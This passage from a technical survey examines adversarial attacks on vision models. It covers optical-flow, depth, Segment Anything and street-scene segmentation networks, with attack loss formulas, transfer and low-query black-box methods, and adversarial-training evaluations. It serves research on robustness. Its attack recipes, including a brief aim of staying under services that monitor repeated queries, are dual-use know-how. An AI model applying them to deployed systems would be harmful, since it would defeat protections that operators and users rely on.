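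Schmalfuss and colleagues conclude that accurate flow networks are less robust. RAFT and the similar GMA were the most accurate and changed most under the zero-flow attack, while the older SpyNet was the least accurate and changed least. Measuring robustness by the size of the change exaggerates this difference, because erasing all motion changes a prediction by exactly the amount of motion it contained. That is about 32 pixels on average for RAFT, while later figures from Agnihotri and colleagues imply that SpyNet predicts less than 15 pixels on similar KITTI scenes. The attack left SpyNet's prediction 4.54 pixels from zero, not much more than RAFT's, but this is roughly a third of SpyNet's clean motion, compared with an eighth for RAFT. By this measure SpyNet still looks more robust, but by a smaller margin.

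### CosPGD without classes

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* describes CosPGD as the unified attack for pixel-wise prediction, because its weights vary smoothly and don't require a pixel to be right or wrong. For a targeted attack on real-valued outputs, Agnihotri and colleagues minimize

$$\sum_i \Big(1 - \cos\big(\mathrm{softmax}(f(x)_i),\ \mathrm{softmax}(y^{tar}_i)\big)\Big)\, L\big(f(x)_i,\, y^{tar}_i\big).$$

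A pixel close to its target gets a small weight, so the attack concentrates on those that are still far away. The softmax takes the two components of a motion vector as if they were the scores of two classes. For the zero-flow target, the formula gives these weights:

| Predicted motion | Distance from zero | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.09 |
| (20, 0) | 20 | 0.29 |
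| (10, 10) | 14.1 | 0 |

The first three rows behave as intended, but the last does not. Softmax depends only on the difference between the components, so diagonal motion with equal components looks the same as no motion. The problem is worse for outputs with a single value per pixel, such as depth. The softmax of one number is always 1, so every pixel would have a weight of 0 in a targeted attack and 1 in an untargeted attack, making the untargeted attack plain PGD. This follows from the published formula, but code may normalize the outputs differently, so anyone using CosPGD on depth should check that the weights vary.

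The weighting did help on optical flow. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked RAFT with the zero-flow target at a budget of about 8/255, on KITTI and on Sintel, a dataset made from an animated film. Sintel's "final" version adds effects such as motion blur. The table gives the remaining distance to the target in pixels.

| Steps | KITTI, PGD | KITTI, CosPGD | Sintel clean, PGD | Sintel clean, CosPGD | Sintel final, PGD | Sintel final, CosPGD |
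|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.4 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 9.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 40 | 7.3 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

PGD and CosPGD perform almost equally at first, when few pixels are near the target, but CosPGD does better later. In the PGD examples, parts of the scene, such as a tree trunk or the outline of a car, keep their original motion. SegPGD was still 7.5 pixels from the target on KITTI after 40 steps, no better than PGD, as expected if its split has no effect. PGD and CosPGD both took fixed steps of about a third of the budget, which makes it hard to move pixels the last short distance to the target. A shrinking step might therefore have helped PGD more than CosPGD.

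CosPGD's advantage largely disappears in untargeted attacks. On KITTI, PGD and CosPGD reached similar average errors. CosPGD left a smaller share of pixels above an error threshold, which Agnihotri and colleagues take as a sign that it spreads moderate changes over more of the image, but fewer, larger errors could produce the same numbers. Among networks that sharpen blurred photographs, CosPGD beat PGD on NAFNet after five and ten steps but had almost no lead after 20, and it matched PGD on two others.

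Agnihotri and colleagues also compared CosPGD with PCFA under PCFA's length limit and found them about equal. The comparison is weak evidence of which is stronger, because both left RAFT about 29 pixels from zero flow on KITTI, while Schmalfuss and colleagues had come within 4 pixels with perturbations made for individual frame pairs. Agnihotri and colleagues' results look much more like those for universal perturbations, although they describe their perturbations as made for each image.

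### Depth maps with a chosen error

A monocular depth network estimates the distance to every visible surface from a single photograph. In *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020) first tried DAG, which pushes the prediction away from the original output and pulls it towards the target. These two aims support each other in segmentation, because probability taken from the original class has to go to other classes, but they can conflict when the network predicts distances.

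Suppose the network puts a car at 20 metres and the attacker wants 22. A loss that combines both aims is

$$|d - 22| - |d - 20|,$$

where $d$ is the predicted distance. It falls from 2 to −2 as $d$ goes from 20 to 22, then stays at −2 however far the car recedes, so nothing stops the prediction at 22. With squared differences, the loss keeps falling for ever. Wong and colleagues call this overshooting. They dropped the push and minimized only the difference from the target, divided by the target depth, so that an error of one metre matters more at 5 metres than at 50.

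They tested this on 200 KITTI street scenes with Monodepth2, running 500 gradient steps per image in about 12 seconds. With the largest perturbation budget, 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 5/255), the attack could make the whole scene appear 5% or 10% closer or farther with an error below about 0.5%. With a tenth of that budget, it still came within about 1% of the 5% targets and 3% of the 10% targets. DAG had a higher error throughout.

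Changing the layout of a scene is harder than rescaling it. Mirroring the depth map left to right took about twice as much noise as scaling it by 10%. Turning it upside down left an error of about 15% even at the largest noise budget, with pieces of cars still at the bottom. When Wong and colleagues showed the network upside-down photographs without any attack, it still placed the lower half, now sky, closer than the upper half, so it has evidently learned that the bottom of a street picture is near. For an indoor network, the upside-down target was easier to reach than the mirrored one. A high error on one target can therefore reflect the network's bias against that target, so a robustness test should include several targets.

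Other attacks made the network predict the depth map of a different street, or changed only a single class or object in the predicted depth map. Vehicles and vegetation were easier to move nearer or farther than people and traffic signs. The attack could also remove a pedestrian from the depth map by altering only pixels outside the pedestrian, much as Nakka and Salzmann's indirect attacks relabelled cars by altering pixels away from them.

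Stereo networks estimate depth by comparing two photographs taken side by side. They output disparity, the horizontal shift of each point between the photographs, which is larger for nearer points. Schmalfuss and colleagues cite earlier work that successfully attacked these networks with iterated FGSM and a momentum variant. *DispBench* (2025), a robustness benchmark for disparity networks, offers FGSM, PGD, two PGD variants and CosPGD, all untargeted so far. Because disparity is one number per pixel, CosPGD may reduce to PGD here.

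### One image, many prompts

Segment Anything (SAM), released by Meta in 2023, produces a mask for whatever the user indicates with a click or a box. It has no list of classes. An image encoder turns the picture into an array of features, a smaller encoder processes the prompt, and a decoder combines the two into a mask.

The direct adaptation changes the mask for one image and one prompt. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) points out that such attacks need to know where the prompt will be. If the user clicks elsewhere on the object, the model may produce the original mask. Attackers can average the loss over many prompts, and one early study used up to 400 points, but every prompt adds computation and the user may still choose one that wasn't included.

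The image features, in contrast, don't depend on the prompt. SAM computes them once and reuses them for every click. Croce and Hein (2023), in *Segment (Almost) Nothing*, therefore ignored the masks and pushed the features as far as possible from their original values:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\|_2^2$$

Here $\phi$ is the image encoder. The attack needs no prompt, no true mask and no decoder. Croce and Hein ran it for 100 steps of AutoPGD and tested it with 589 clicks on objects in 100 ADE20K images. They also trained universal perturbations on 100 other images. The table gives the average IoU between SAM's mask and the true mask. On clean images, this average was 59.86%.

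| Budget | Perturbation made for each image | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 16.71% | 58.98% |
| 2/255 | 11.63% | 45.09% |
| 4/255 | 9.42% | 20.08% |
| 8/255 | 7.33% | 11.24% |

In the reported examples, extra clicks generally failed to restore the mask, but the attack couldn't completely erase the correct mask when the prompt was a box around the whole image.

Feature distance is only a proxy for damage to the mask, because features can change a lot in directions that don't affect the decoder's output. Later attacks are more selective. *Robust SAM* (2025), for instance, searches for the features that matter for both click and box prompts and suppresses them.

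### Video memory and text prompts

SAM2 extended SAM to video. The user marks an object in the first frame, and the model follows it using the stored prompt and a memory of features from recent frames. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Vanish into Thin Air*, found that attacks designed for SAM lost most of their effect on SAM2. With a perturbation budget of 10/255, a universal attack called DarkSAM cut SAM's score by 98% of its clean value but SAM2's by only 22%. When they perturbed a single frame in the middle of a video, the memory of clean frames kept the mask largely intact.

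UAP-SAM2 adds the same universal perturbation to every frame. Its loss moves the encoder's features away from those of the clean frame and makes consecutive frames look different to the model, so that the memory of earlier frames misleads it. Another loss term uses random prompts from different image regions to make the model label the object as background. With click prompts, three versions of SAM2 still averaged 38 to 49% mIoU under this attack.

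SAM3 also accepts a phrase such as "yellow bus" and segments every matching object. It first estimates whether the concept is present at all. Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, give the score of candidate mask $i$ as

$$s_i = \sigma(\ell_i)\,\sigma(p),$$

where $\sigma$ converts a raw score into a probability, $\ell_i$ is the score of the candidate and $p$ that of the concept's presence. The model discards candidates whose $s_i$ is too low. A perfectly drawn mask can therefore vanish because the model believes there is no bus in the picture.

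Their universal attack lowers $s_i$, shrinks the remaining masks, moves them away from their clean positions and distorts the image features. At 8/255, it reduced mask average precision from 59.4% to 18.7% across five datasets. Targeting the presence score without the candidate scores only reduced it to 57.3%, so attacking this new component by itself does little damage. Feature distortion was the most important term in the loss. GRAT, an older attack on SAM that they adapted to the same setting, reduced average precision to 21.8%, so most of the damage didn't require a design specific to SAM3.

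In the same tests, UAP-SAM2 barely affected SAM3, leaving its score at 56.8%. But *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, published a month later in September 2026, reports that UAP-SAM2 cut SAM3's video mIoU from 68.5% to 1.2% with phrases as prompts on SA-Co, the dataset released with the model. The two papers used similar budgets, 8/255 and 10/255, but very different amounts of training. Wang and colleagues made 200 updates, two for each of 100 images, while the September paper trained on 1,500 frames for 15 rounds. The metrics and test sets differ too, but the short training is probably the main reason the older attacks looked so weak in the August tests.

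The September paper's own attack, AdvPCS, trains on the prompts that are hardest to attack. To find them, it rewords the phrase, shifts the click and enlarges the box, each time keeping the version that gives the model the highest confidence that the object is present. It then lowers that confidence for all three kinds of prompt together. With phrase prompts, AdvPCS cut video mIoU on SA-Co from 70.2% to 4.6%, averaged over SAM3 and two related models.

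Box prompts were the hardest to overcome, even though one term of the loss weighted them five times as heavily as other prompts. On three other video datasets, SAM3 kept 6 to 8% mIoU with clicks but 25 to 41% with boxes. On single frames from the same datasets, it kept only 4 to 8% with boxes, so the video memory seems to preserve much of the information from a box. Testing with only clicks or phrases would therefore make the model look more fragile than it is for users who draw boxes.

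The table sets out the main changes for each type of output.

| Output | What the classifier recipe assumes | What breaks | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | The outputs stay the same set during the attack | The detector proposes new boxes and classifies them correctly | Attack a dense set of overlapping boxes, then rerun the whole detector |
| Motion vectors | Every output is right or wrong | There are no flipped pixels to leave out | Minimize the end-point error to a target such as zero motion |
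| Depth or disparity | Moving away from the old output helps to reach the target | The prediction overshoots | Minimize only the relative distance to the target |
| Prompted masks | The image alone determines the output | Another click or box brings the mask back | Distort the encoder's features and train on varied prompts |
| Prompted masks in video | The network treats each image separately | Memory of earlier frames restores the mask | Perturb every frame and disrupt the memory |

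## Attacking a model without access to its gradients

Without the target model's weights, an attacker can compute the perturbation on a substitute model, or query the target with altered images and adjust them based on its outputs. Researchers have adapted both approaches from classification to dense prediction. In early tests on segmentation, perturbations from substitute models seemed so weak that many researchers thought the networks were naturally resistant to them.

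### Perturbations from a substitute network

Xie and colleagues added the perturbations from their DAG attack to images, then tested networks that DAG had not attacked on those images. The table shows mIoU on Pascal VOC. The substitutes are the AlexNet and VGG versions of the network by Long and colleagues. DeepLab is a different segmentation design, used here with a VGG or ResNet backbone.

| Perturbation computed on | VGG network | VGG network, larger training set | DeepLab, VGG | DeepLab, ResNet |
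|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.49 | 67.09 | 70.72 | 76.11 |
| AlexNet network | 64.82 | 66.54 | 70.18 | 75.45 |
| VGG network | 4.09 | 16.36 | 45.16 | 73.98 |
| Sum of both | 4.23 | 17.59 | 43.95 | 73.26 |

The perturbation computed on the VGG network cost the VGG-based DeepLab 25.6 points but the ResNet-based one only 2.1.

A shared backbone helped perturbations transfer more than a shared task did. A perturbation computed on the VGG version of the detector Faster R-CNN lowered the VGG segmentation network's mIoU from 54.87% to 43.06%. In the other direction, the segmentation network's perturbation lowered the detector's mean average precision from 68.88% to 56.33%. A perturbation from a ZFNet detector, which performs the same task with a different backbone, lowered the VGG detector's precision by only about two points.

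Xie and colleagues also added finished perturbations together. They assumed that different architectures produce roughly orthogonal perturbations, so each would keep its effect when combined with another. The losses were approximately additive. On the ResNet-based DeepLab, the AlexNet and VGG perturbations lowered the score by 0.7 and 2.1 points separately and by 2.9 together, still a small loss. Summing was more useful in detection, where perturbations from a ZFNet and a VGG detector reduced the precision of R-FCN, a ResNet-based detector, from 76.40% to 72.29% and 70.55% separately, and to 63.93% together.

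DAG isn't a good test of transferability. It stops as soon as the substitute model mislabels every attacked pixel, and it typically changes each pixel by less than one intensity level. A network with slightly different decision boundaries may therefore classify most of the attacked pixels correctly.

### Damage without control

Metzen and colleagues trained a universal perturbation to make FCN-8s predict a fixed street scene, changing each pixel value by up to 10 levels. They then applied it to PSPNet, which they had not used to train the perturbation. The IoU between PSPNet's prediction and the true labels on Cityscapes fell from 75.8% to 8.8%. But the IoU between its prediction and the target scene was only 9.5%, so the attacker could ruin the output but not control what replaced it.

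Changing the dataset reduced control over the output much less. On CamVid, the same perturbation still made FCN-8s assign the target label to 78% of pixels, though this share isn't directly comparable with the 9.5% IoU. An untargeted attack only has to disturb the features enough to change the predicted class at each pixel. An attack meant to produce a particular scene also has to suit the way the network turns those features into labels, which probably varies more between networks than the features do.

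Xiao et al. tested targeted attacks on three networks with the same architecture but different initial weights. They found that the attacks transferred poorly in segmentation and suggested that a perturbation may concentrate on one region of the image while different models capture the spatial context differently.

### Too many steps and too few scales

These results, and Arnab and colleagues' finding that perturbations often fail at a different image scale, encouraged the view that segmentation networks resist attacks crafted on substitute models. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) argued against this view in *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer*, saying that the attacks had used an unsuitable number of steps and had ignored scale.

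In experiments on classifiers, transferability first rose with the number of steps and then fell. A two-step perturbation is too weak, and after about 100 steps the perturbation fits details of the substitute that other models don't share. This overfitting was stronger on ResNet than on VGG, which Gu and colleagues attribute to ResNet's skip connections.

The difference was larger in segmentation. Perturbations computed on a ResNet-based PSPNet began to overfit after about five steps, while those computed on the VGG-based FCN-8s showed no overfitting after 10,000. Gu and colleagues suspect that averaging the loss over all pixels makes the gradient follow the substitute more closely. But the attack on FCN-8s also averages over pixels, so this can't be the whole explanation.

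Transferability was still limited even where there was no overfitting. Gu and colleagues attributed this to the way segmentation networks recognise objects at several scales. Their method, dynamic scaling, randomly resizes the image and its label map together at each of many steps. The table gives mIoU on Pascal VOC at a budget of 0.03, or about 7.7/255.

| Substitute | Target | Clean | Fixed scale | Dynamic scaling |
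|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-8s, VGG | PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 79.11 | 40.32 | 20.38 |
| FCN-8s, VGG | DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 | 80.55 | 41.19 | 23.70 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | 78.17 | 6.57 | 2.56 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 | 80.55 | 38.98 | 18.57 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | FCN-8s, VGG | 69.10 | 44.17 | 19.95 |

Even at a fixed scale, perturbations from the VGG network roughly halved the scores of ResNet-based networks. In the DAG tests, perturbations transferred across the same kind of change in backbone barely lowered scores. The two papers used different networks, but much of the apparent resistance in 2017 probably came from DAG's very small perturbations.

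The PSPNet rows also show that the choice of substitute can mislead a tester. Perturbations made on PSPNet left DeepLabV3 with 6.57% when the two networks had the same type of backbone, but 38.98% when DeepLabV3 had the deeper ResNet. An attacker who doesn't know the target's backbone therefore can't assume the attack will achieve the lower figure.

### Attacking features instead of labels

A loss that makes a white-box attack stronger does not necessarily make it more transferable. In *FSPGD*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) computed perturbations on a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone at a budget of 8/255. The table shows mIoU on Pascal VOC for that network and three others. NI and DI are classifier attacks designed to transfer between models. NI adds a form of momentum to the steps, and DI randomly resizes the image.

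| Network | Clean | PGD | SegPGD | CosPGD | NI | DI | FSPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 (substitute) | 80.22 | 7.72 | 5.41 | 1.84 | 7.71 | 6.41 | 3.39 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 78.39 | 54.73 | 54.10 | 56.63 | 33.49 | 32.00 | 22.24 |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 | 82.88 | 59.41 | 58.95 | 64.37 | 38.52 | 35.25 | 16.84 |
| FCN, VGG | 59.80 | 45.70 | 45.43 | 45.99 | 32.94 | 37.34 | 19.81 |

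CosPGD was the strongest attack on the substitute model but slightly weaker than PGD on all three target models. The classifier methods NI and DI did much better on the targets than the segmentation losses did.

Park and colleagues argue that gradients based on the output labels fit the substitute too closely and leave the relations between objects intact. In one of their examples, the wheels of a bicycle still had similar features in the target network after PGD, SegPGD or CosPGD, and the prediction hardly changed. FSPGD therefore attacks features from the middle of the encoder. With $f_i$ as the feature vector at position $i$ of $N$, it uses two measures of similarity:

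$$L_{ex} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \cos\big(f_i(x),\, f_i(x+\delta)\big), \qquad L_{in} = \frac{1}{2K}\sum_{(p,q)\in S} \cos\big(f_p(x+\delta),\, f_q(x+\delta)\big)$$

$L_{ex}$ compares the features before and after the attack. $L_{in}$ compares pairs of positions within the attacked image, where $S$ contains the $K$ pairs whose clean features had a cosine above 0.5, such as two wheels. The attack tries to lower

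$$\frac{t}{T}L_{ex} + \Big(1-\frac{t}{T}\Big)L_{in}$$

at step $t$ of $T$, so it starts by making similar objects look different and ends by moving all features away from their original values. (The published algorithm adds the sign of this gradient, which would make the features more similar. An implementation has to subtract it.)

The relations between objects seem to matter less than Park and colleagues suggest. Using $L_{ex}$ alone left the three targets at 24.81%, 18.13% and 20.01%, close to the full method, while using $L_{in}$ alone left them at 60.96%, 61.92% and 37.09%. Most of the improvement therefore came from simply attacking features.

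The choice of layer had a much larger effect. With features from near the end of the encoder, the attack reduced the substitute's mIoU to 1.92% but left the ResNet-101 targets at about 70%. Park and colleagues chose the layer with the lowest average mIoU in tests that included the target networks, which an attacker without access to them could not do. Neighbouring layers gave similar results on ResNet-50, but on a PSPNet with ResNet-101, moving from the tenth block of the third stage to the second raised one target's mIoU under attack from 12.48% to 34.19%.

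FSPGD's results also look less novel beside those of dynamic scaling, an older method. Attacks transferred from a PSPNet with ResNet-50 left the corresponding PSPNet, DeepLabV3 and FCN targets at 16.10%, 18.57% and 19.95% with dynamic scaling, and at 22.24%, 16.84% and 19.81% with FSPGD. Resizing the image may therefore achieve about as much as attacking its features. The models and numbers of steps differ, so these figures don't establish which method is stronger, and Park and colleagues didn't include dynamic scaling in their comparison.

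*GenSeg*, published by Zhang, Shi and colleagues in 2024, presented a feature attack on semantic segmentation before FSPGD, which Park and colleagues describe as the first such attack. *GenSeg* trains a generator network to produce a perturbation in a single forward pass. The training loss moves features away from their clean values and from the average feature of their class. The generator can also attack instance segmentation, which separates individual objects, and panoptic segmentation, which combines individual objects with regions such as sky.

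### Hiding parts of the image

*SegTrans*, from October 2025, attributes poor transferability to two causes. First, a network can use context to recognise an object, such as a rider to recognise a damaged motorcycle, which may undo the effect of the perturbation. Second, a perturbation relies on the features its substitute model uses, and heat maps show that different networks attend to different parts of the same object.

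The attack divides the image into 16 cells, keeps a random square of 32 by 32 pixels in each and blacks out the rest. At every step, it sums the cross-entropy gradients from five such copies. The perturbation then has to work on many different fragments of the scene, which is meant to make it depend less on how one network uses context.

The comparison below uses FCN with ResNet-50 as the substitute and DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-101 as the target. The clean mIoU on Pascal VOC is 75.62%. The last column gives the root-mean-square change per pixel value, estimated from the peak signal-to-noise ratios that *SegTrans* reports for the attacked images. MI-FGSM is a classifier attack that uses momentum.

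| Attack | mIoU left | Typical change, in levels |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 37.7% | 3.3 |
| SegPGD | 34.3% | 3.3 |
| CosPGD | 36.5% | 3.3 |
| MI-FGSM | 24.5% | 6.2 |
| EBAD | 25.7% | 3.3 |
| SegTrans | 13.0% | 7.5 |

All the attacks had the same budget of 8/255, but SegTrans changed nearly every pixel value by the full amount, while PGD used less than half of it on average. Some of SegTrans's advantage may therefore come from a larger perturbation. Size alone doesn't explain the advantage, since random noise lowered the target model's score by only about 2.5 points. A better test would give PGD a step size and number of steps that let it use the whole budget.

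*SegTrans* states that its attack's speed is within 6% of PGD's, but in its measurements on Pascal VOC the attack was 18% slower, processing 1.93 images per second compared with 2.36 for PGD.

### Several substitutes at once

EBAD, which Cai and colleagues published in 2023, attacks dense prediction models with an ensemble of substitutes. Xie and colleagues had added up finished perturbations. An ensemble attack instead combines the substitutes' losses at each step, so that a single perturbation has to work on all of them within one budget:

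$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ \sum_{m} w_m\, L_m\big(f_m(x+\delta),\, y_m\big)$$

Here $f_m$ is substitute $m$, $L_m$ its loss, $y_m$ its labels and $w_m$ its weight. EBAD adjusts the weights during the attack. They matter especially when the substitutes perform different tasks, because a detector's loss and a segmentation network's loss can have very different scales. If one gradient is a hundred times larger than the other, it determines the sign at almost every pixel, and the other network has almost no effect on the attack.

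In the *SegTrans* tests, EBAD lowered mIoU more than PGD in all 12 combinations of dataset, target and substitute, but took more than twice as long per image. MI-FGSM, which needs only one substitute, was slightly stronger than EBAD in all three tests on Pascal VOC with DeepLabV3+ as the target, while EBAD was stronger in five of six tests on Cityscapes. SegTrans lowered mIoU by 8.5 points more than EBAD on average, although EBAD's perturbations again used much less of the budget.

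### Half a million answers to one query

Query attacks need no substitute model, but they adapt poorly if the attacker treats a segmentation network as a large classifier. Many label-only attacks on classifiers start with an image that the model already mislabels and move it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. Segmentation has no single label to check, so to adapt two of these attacks, PointWise and SparseEvo, Song et al. had to count an attack as successful once the share of changed pixel labels passed a chosen threshold.

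A single score for the whole image also hides how individual pixels changed. If a change to the image flips 1,000 pixels and returns 1,000 others to their original class, the share of flipped pixels stays the same, and the attacker may discard the useful part of the change along with the harmful part. A search guided by this score can also spend most of its queries on large regions that flip easily rather than on smaller classes.

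The search space is a problem too. An attacker who moves every value of a 1024 by 512 colour image either up or down by the full budget has about 1.6 million signs to choose. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, give a bound for random guessing. With $d$ values, finding a sign pattern whose cosine similarity to the gradient is at least $\zeta$, with probability $1-\eta$, requires about

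$$m \ge \ln(1/\eta)\; e^{C d \zeta^2}$$

guesses, where $C$ is a constant of at least 1. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, a similarity of 0.1 and even odds, this is already about 15 trillion guesses if $C=1$. An attack can succeed with a poorer match to the gradient, but it still needs some way to reduce the number of choices.

*Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2024) proposes the Discrete Linear Attack, which perturbs the image in stripes. Each row or each column gets a single sign, so the attack chooses hundreds of signs at a time instead of more than a million. It uses the first fifth of its queries to try random horizontal and vertical patterns, and the rest to refine the best one in progressively smaller blocks. In a case study with 50 and 200 queries, patterns that changed every value by the full budget always gave a lower mIoU than the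 alternatives.

Segmentation also has an advantage for the attacker, because each query returns a label for every pixel. A small change to the image may flip a few of these labels, while a classifier's single label may stay the same for hundreds of queries. An attack that treats the pixel labels separately therefore has much more information to work with.

### Changing a few pixels, class by class

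SegPAR, which Song et al. published in August 2026, scores its changes to the image separately for each class. It uses only the target network's predicted labels and changes a small share of the pixels, setting each colour channel of a changed pixel to either 0 or 255. The attack first records which pixels the target network assigns to each class. A small network, trained by reinforcement learning during the attack, then takes the part of the image containing each class as input and selects pixels to change there. After every query, each class gets its own reward based on the labels in its region.

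Song et al. started from RFPAR, an attack developed for classifiers and detectors, and changed how it counts progress. RFPAR's adapted reward counts every label that differs from the previous step. The new *discrepancy reward* compares each label with the network's original prediction:

| What happens to a pixel | Previous reward | Discrepancy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Its original label changes | +1 | +1 |
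| It returns to its original label | +1 | −1 |
| It moves from one changed label to another | +1 | 0 |

With the previous reward, the attack could earn points by undoing its own success.

The tests used 100 images from each dataset, at most 1,000 queries per image and a target of changing about 5% of the pixels. The table gives mIoU on Cityscapes.

| Network | Clean | PointWise | SparseEvo | RFPAR | SegPAR |
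|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3 | 79.8% | 43.3% | 22.8% | 17.6% | 10.1% |
| PSPNet | 79.3% | 39.1% | 24.6% | 15.3% | 5.7% |
| SegFormer | 80.2% | 59.4% | 60.2% | 56.6% | 34.1% |
| SETR | 78.0% | 60.7% | 60.2% | 52.7% | 48.1% |

SegPAR changed between 3.3% and 4.0% of the pixels in these tests. On Pascal VOC, it reduced DeepLabV3's mIoU from 86.1% to 23.8% by changing about 2.2% of the input, using 680 queries on average. The two transformers, SegFormer and SETR, were more robust than the convolutional networks. Song et al. attribute this to the transformers' use of global context, though the experiment doesn't isolate attention from other differences between the networks.

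Much of the improvement on Pascal VOC came from the reward. When Song et al. used it in RFPAR, DeepLabV3's mIoU under attack fell from 46.6% to 27.7%. With Sparse-RS, a simple random search, the reward lowered the mIoU from 42.3% to 25.8%. This is close to SegPAR's 23.8%, but Sparse-RS changed twice as many pixels. On Cityscapes, the new reward made RFPAR slightly weaker, leaving an mIoU of 21.0% instead of 17.6%. Song et al. suggest that new flips are too rare in such a large search space to guide the attack, and that dividing the image by class solves this.

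These perturbations look more like faulty camera pixels than faint noise, and they are not comparable with those under a budget of 8/255. Changing 3.5% of the pixels by half the brightness range gives a root-mean-square change of about 24 levels across the image, three times the most that an 8/255 attack can produce.

SegPAR often did more damage than PGD$_0$, a white-box attack that also changes only a few pixels, and came close to a newer one, sPGD. But the white-box attacks used plain cross-entropy and had 200 gradient steps for each number of changed pixels, while SegPAR had up to 1,000 queries, so this is weak evidence that labels are nearly as useful as gradients. Song et al. call for stronger white-box attacks of this kind.

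### Attacks with fifty queries

A thousand queries per image may be too many when a service charges for each one or monitors repeated requests. DPAttack, by Liu and colleagues, is designed to succeed with far fewer. It changes every pixel value by the same amount and searches for the right directions, up or down.

An earlier attack, ADBA, starts by increasing every value, then reverses the signs of these changes in progressively smaller blocks of equal size. If a block contains values that should move in opposite directions, their effects partly cancel and the query provides little information. DPAttack starts with a pattern based on the image's frequencies, which requires no queries. It then reverses signs in groups that follow this pattern instead of in fixed blocks.

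Liu and colleagues tested both on Segment Anything and on Faster R-CNN with at most 50 queries per image. The DPAttack figures are for its most successful variant.

| Task | Attack | Success rate | Median queries when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | ADBA | 4.5% | 35 |
| Segmentation | DPAttack | 36.0% | 6 |
| Detection | ADBA | 17.0% | 29 |
| Detection | DPAttack | 43.5% | 6 |

With 1,000 queries, the same variant was still ahead by more than 24 percentage points in segmentation and 31 in detection.

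A median of six queries leaves little room for a search, so the starting pattern probably accounts for many of the successes. The low query count is encouraging for an attacker, but the segmentation result is for a promptable model that produces masks, rather than a model that assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene. The success rate for a promptable model also depends on how much of the mask must change for an attack to count as a success, so the 36% can't be compared directly with the mIoU figures for SegPAR.

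## Testing and training defended segmentation models

Most defended segmentation models come from adversarial training, which runs an attack inside the training loop. At each update, the attack perturbs the images against the current weights $\theta$, and training then lowers the loss on the perturbed images:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L_{seg}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

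In practice, a few steps of PGD approximate the inner maximum. The attack runs at every update, so $k$ steps multiply the computation needed for training by about $k+1$. Using only a few steps is a bigger compromise in segmentation than in classification, because changing the predictions for most pixels takes many more steps than changing one image label. A model trained on a weak attack may resist that attack and little else, and testing it with an equally weak attack won't reveal the problem.

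### The collapse of DDC-AT

In 2021, Xu, Zhao and Jia published dynamic divide-and-conquer adversarial training (DDC-AT), the first thorough attempt at adversarial training for segmentation networks. The method adds branches to the network during training and divides the pixels between them. Half of each training batch is clean images, and the other half is images altered by a three-step attack.

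The resulting models looked robust and lost almost nothing on clean images. Gu and colleagues objected that the tests had used much the same settings as tests of classifiers. They attacked the published weights with up to 100 steps of PGD at 8/255. They also trained their own PSPNets on PGD and SegPGD images, again with half of each batch clean. The table gives the remaining mIoU.

| Training of the PSPNet | Pascal VOC, 10 steps | Pascal VOC, 100 steps | Cityscapes, 10 steps | Cityscapes, 100 steps |
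|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.2% | 3.4% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| DDC-AT | 28.5% | 10.5% | 24.4% | 13.0% |
| PGD, 3 steps | 20.0% | 13.9% | 28.8% | 4.0% |
| SegPGD, 3 steps | 26.6% | 14.5% | 33.5% | 13.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 21.8% | 17.0% | 26.0% | 22.8% |
| SegPGD, 7 steps | 25.7% | 19.2% | 27.1% | 23.1% |

A test with few attack steps also ranks the models wrongly. On Pascal VOC, DDC-AT has the highest score in the table after ten steps but the lowest of the defended models after 100. On Cityscapes, it scores below ordinary three-step PGD training after ten steps but nine points above it after 100.

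The model trained on three-step PGD came close to zero, while DDC-AT kept 10 to 13%. Halmosi and Jelasity showed that this remainder was not real robustness. On Cityscapes, with a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), the DDC-AT PSPNet kept 28.7% mIoU after six steps of PGD and 14.3% after 120 steps, but only 0.5% after 120 steps of another attack, CIRA+.

CIRA+ attacks the output and the backbone's features together. It maximizes

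$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,L_{seg}\big(f(x+\delta),y\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(\phi(x+\delta),\,z\big),$$

where $\phi$ is the backbone and $z$ a random vector. The second term pulls the features in an arbitrary direction, almost certainly far from their original one. Used alone, the feature term left 10.9%, and cross-entropy with the same optimizer left 13.0%. Only the combination broke the model.

Croce and colleagues found that the Pascal VOC version failed at a much smaller budget, 2/255, where their ensemble of attacks reduced its pixel accuracy to 0.2%. They write that SegPGD still indicates robustness at this budget, but this is an exaggeration. With 300 steps, SegPGD, the older attack, reduced accuracy to 3.9%, which supports nearly the same conclusion.

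### Why weak attacks in training give false robustness

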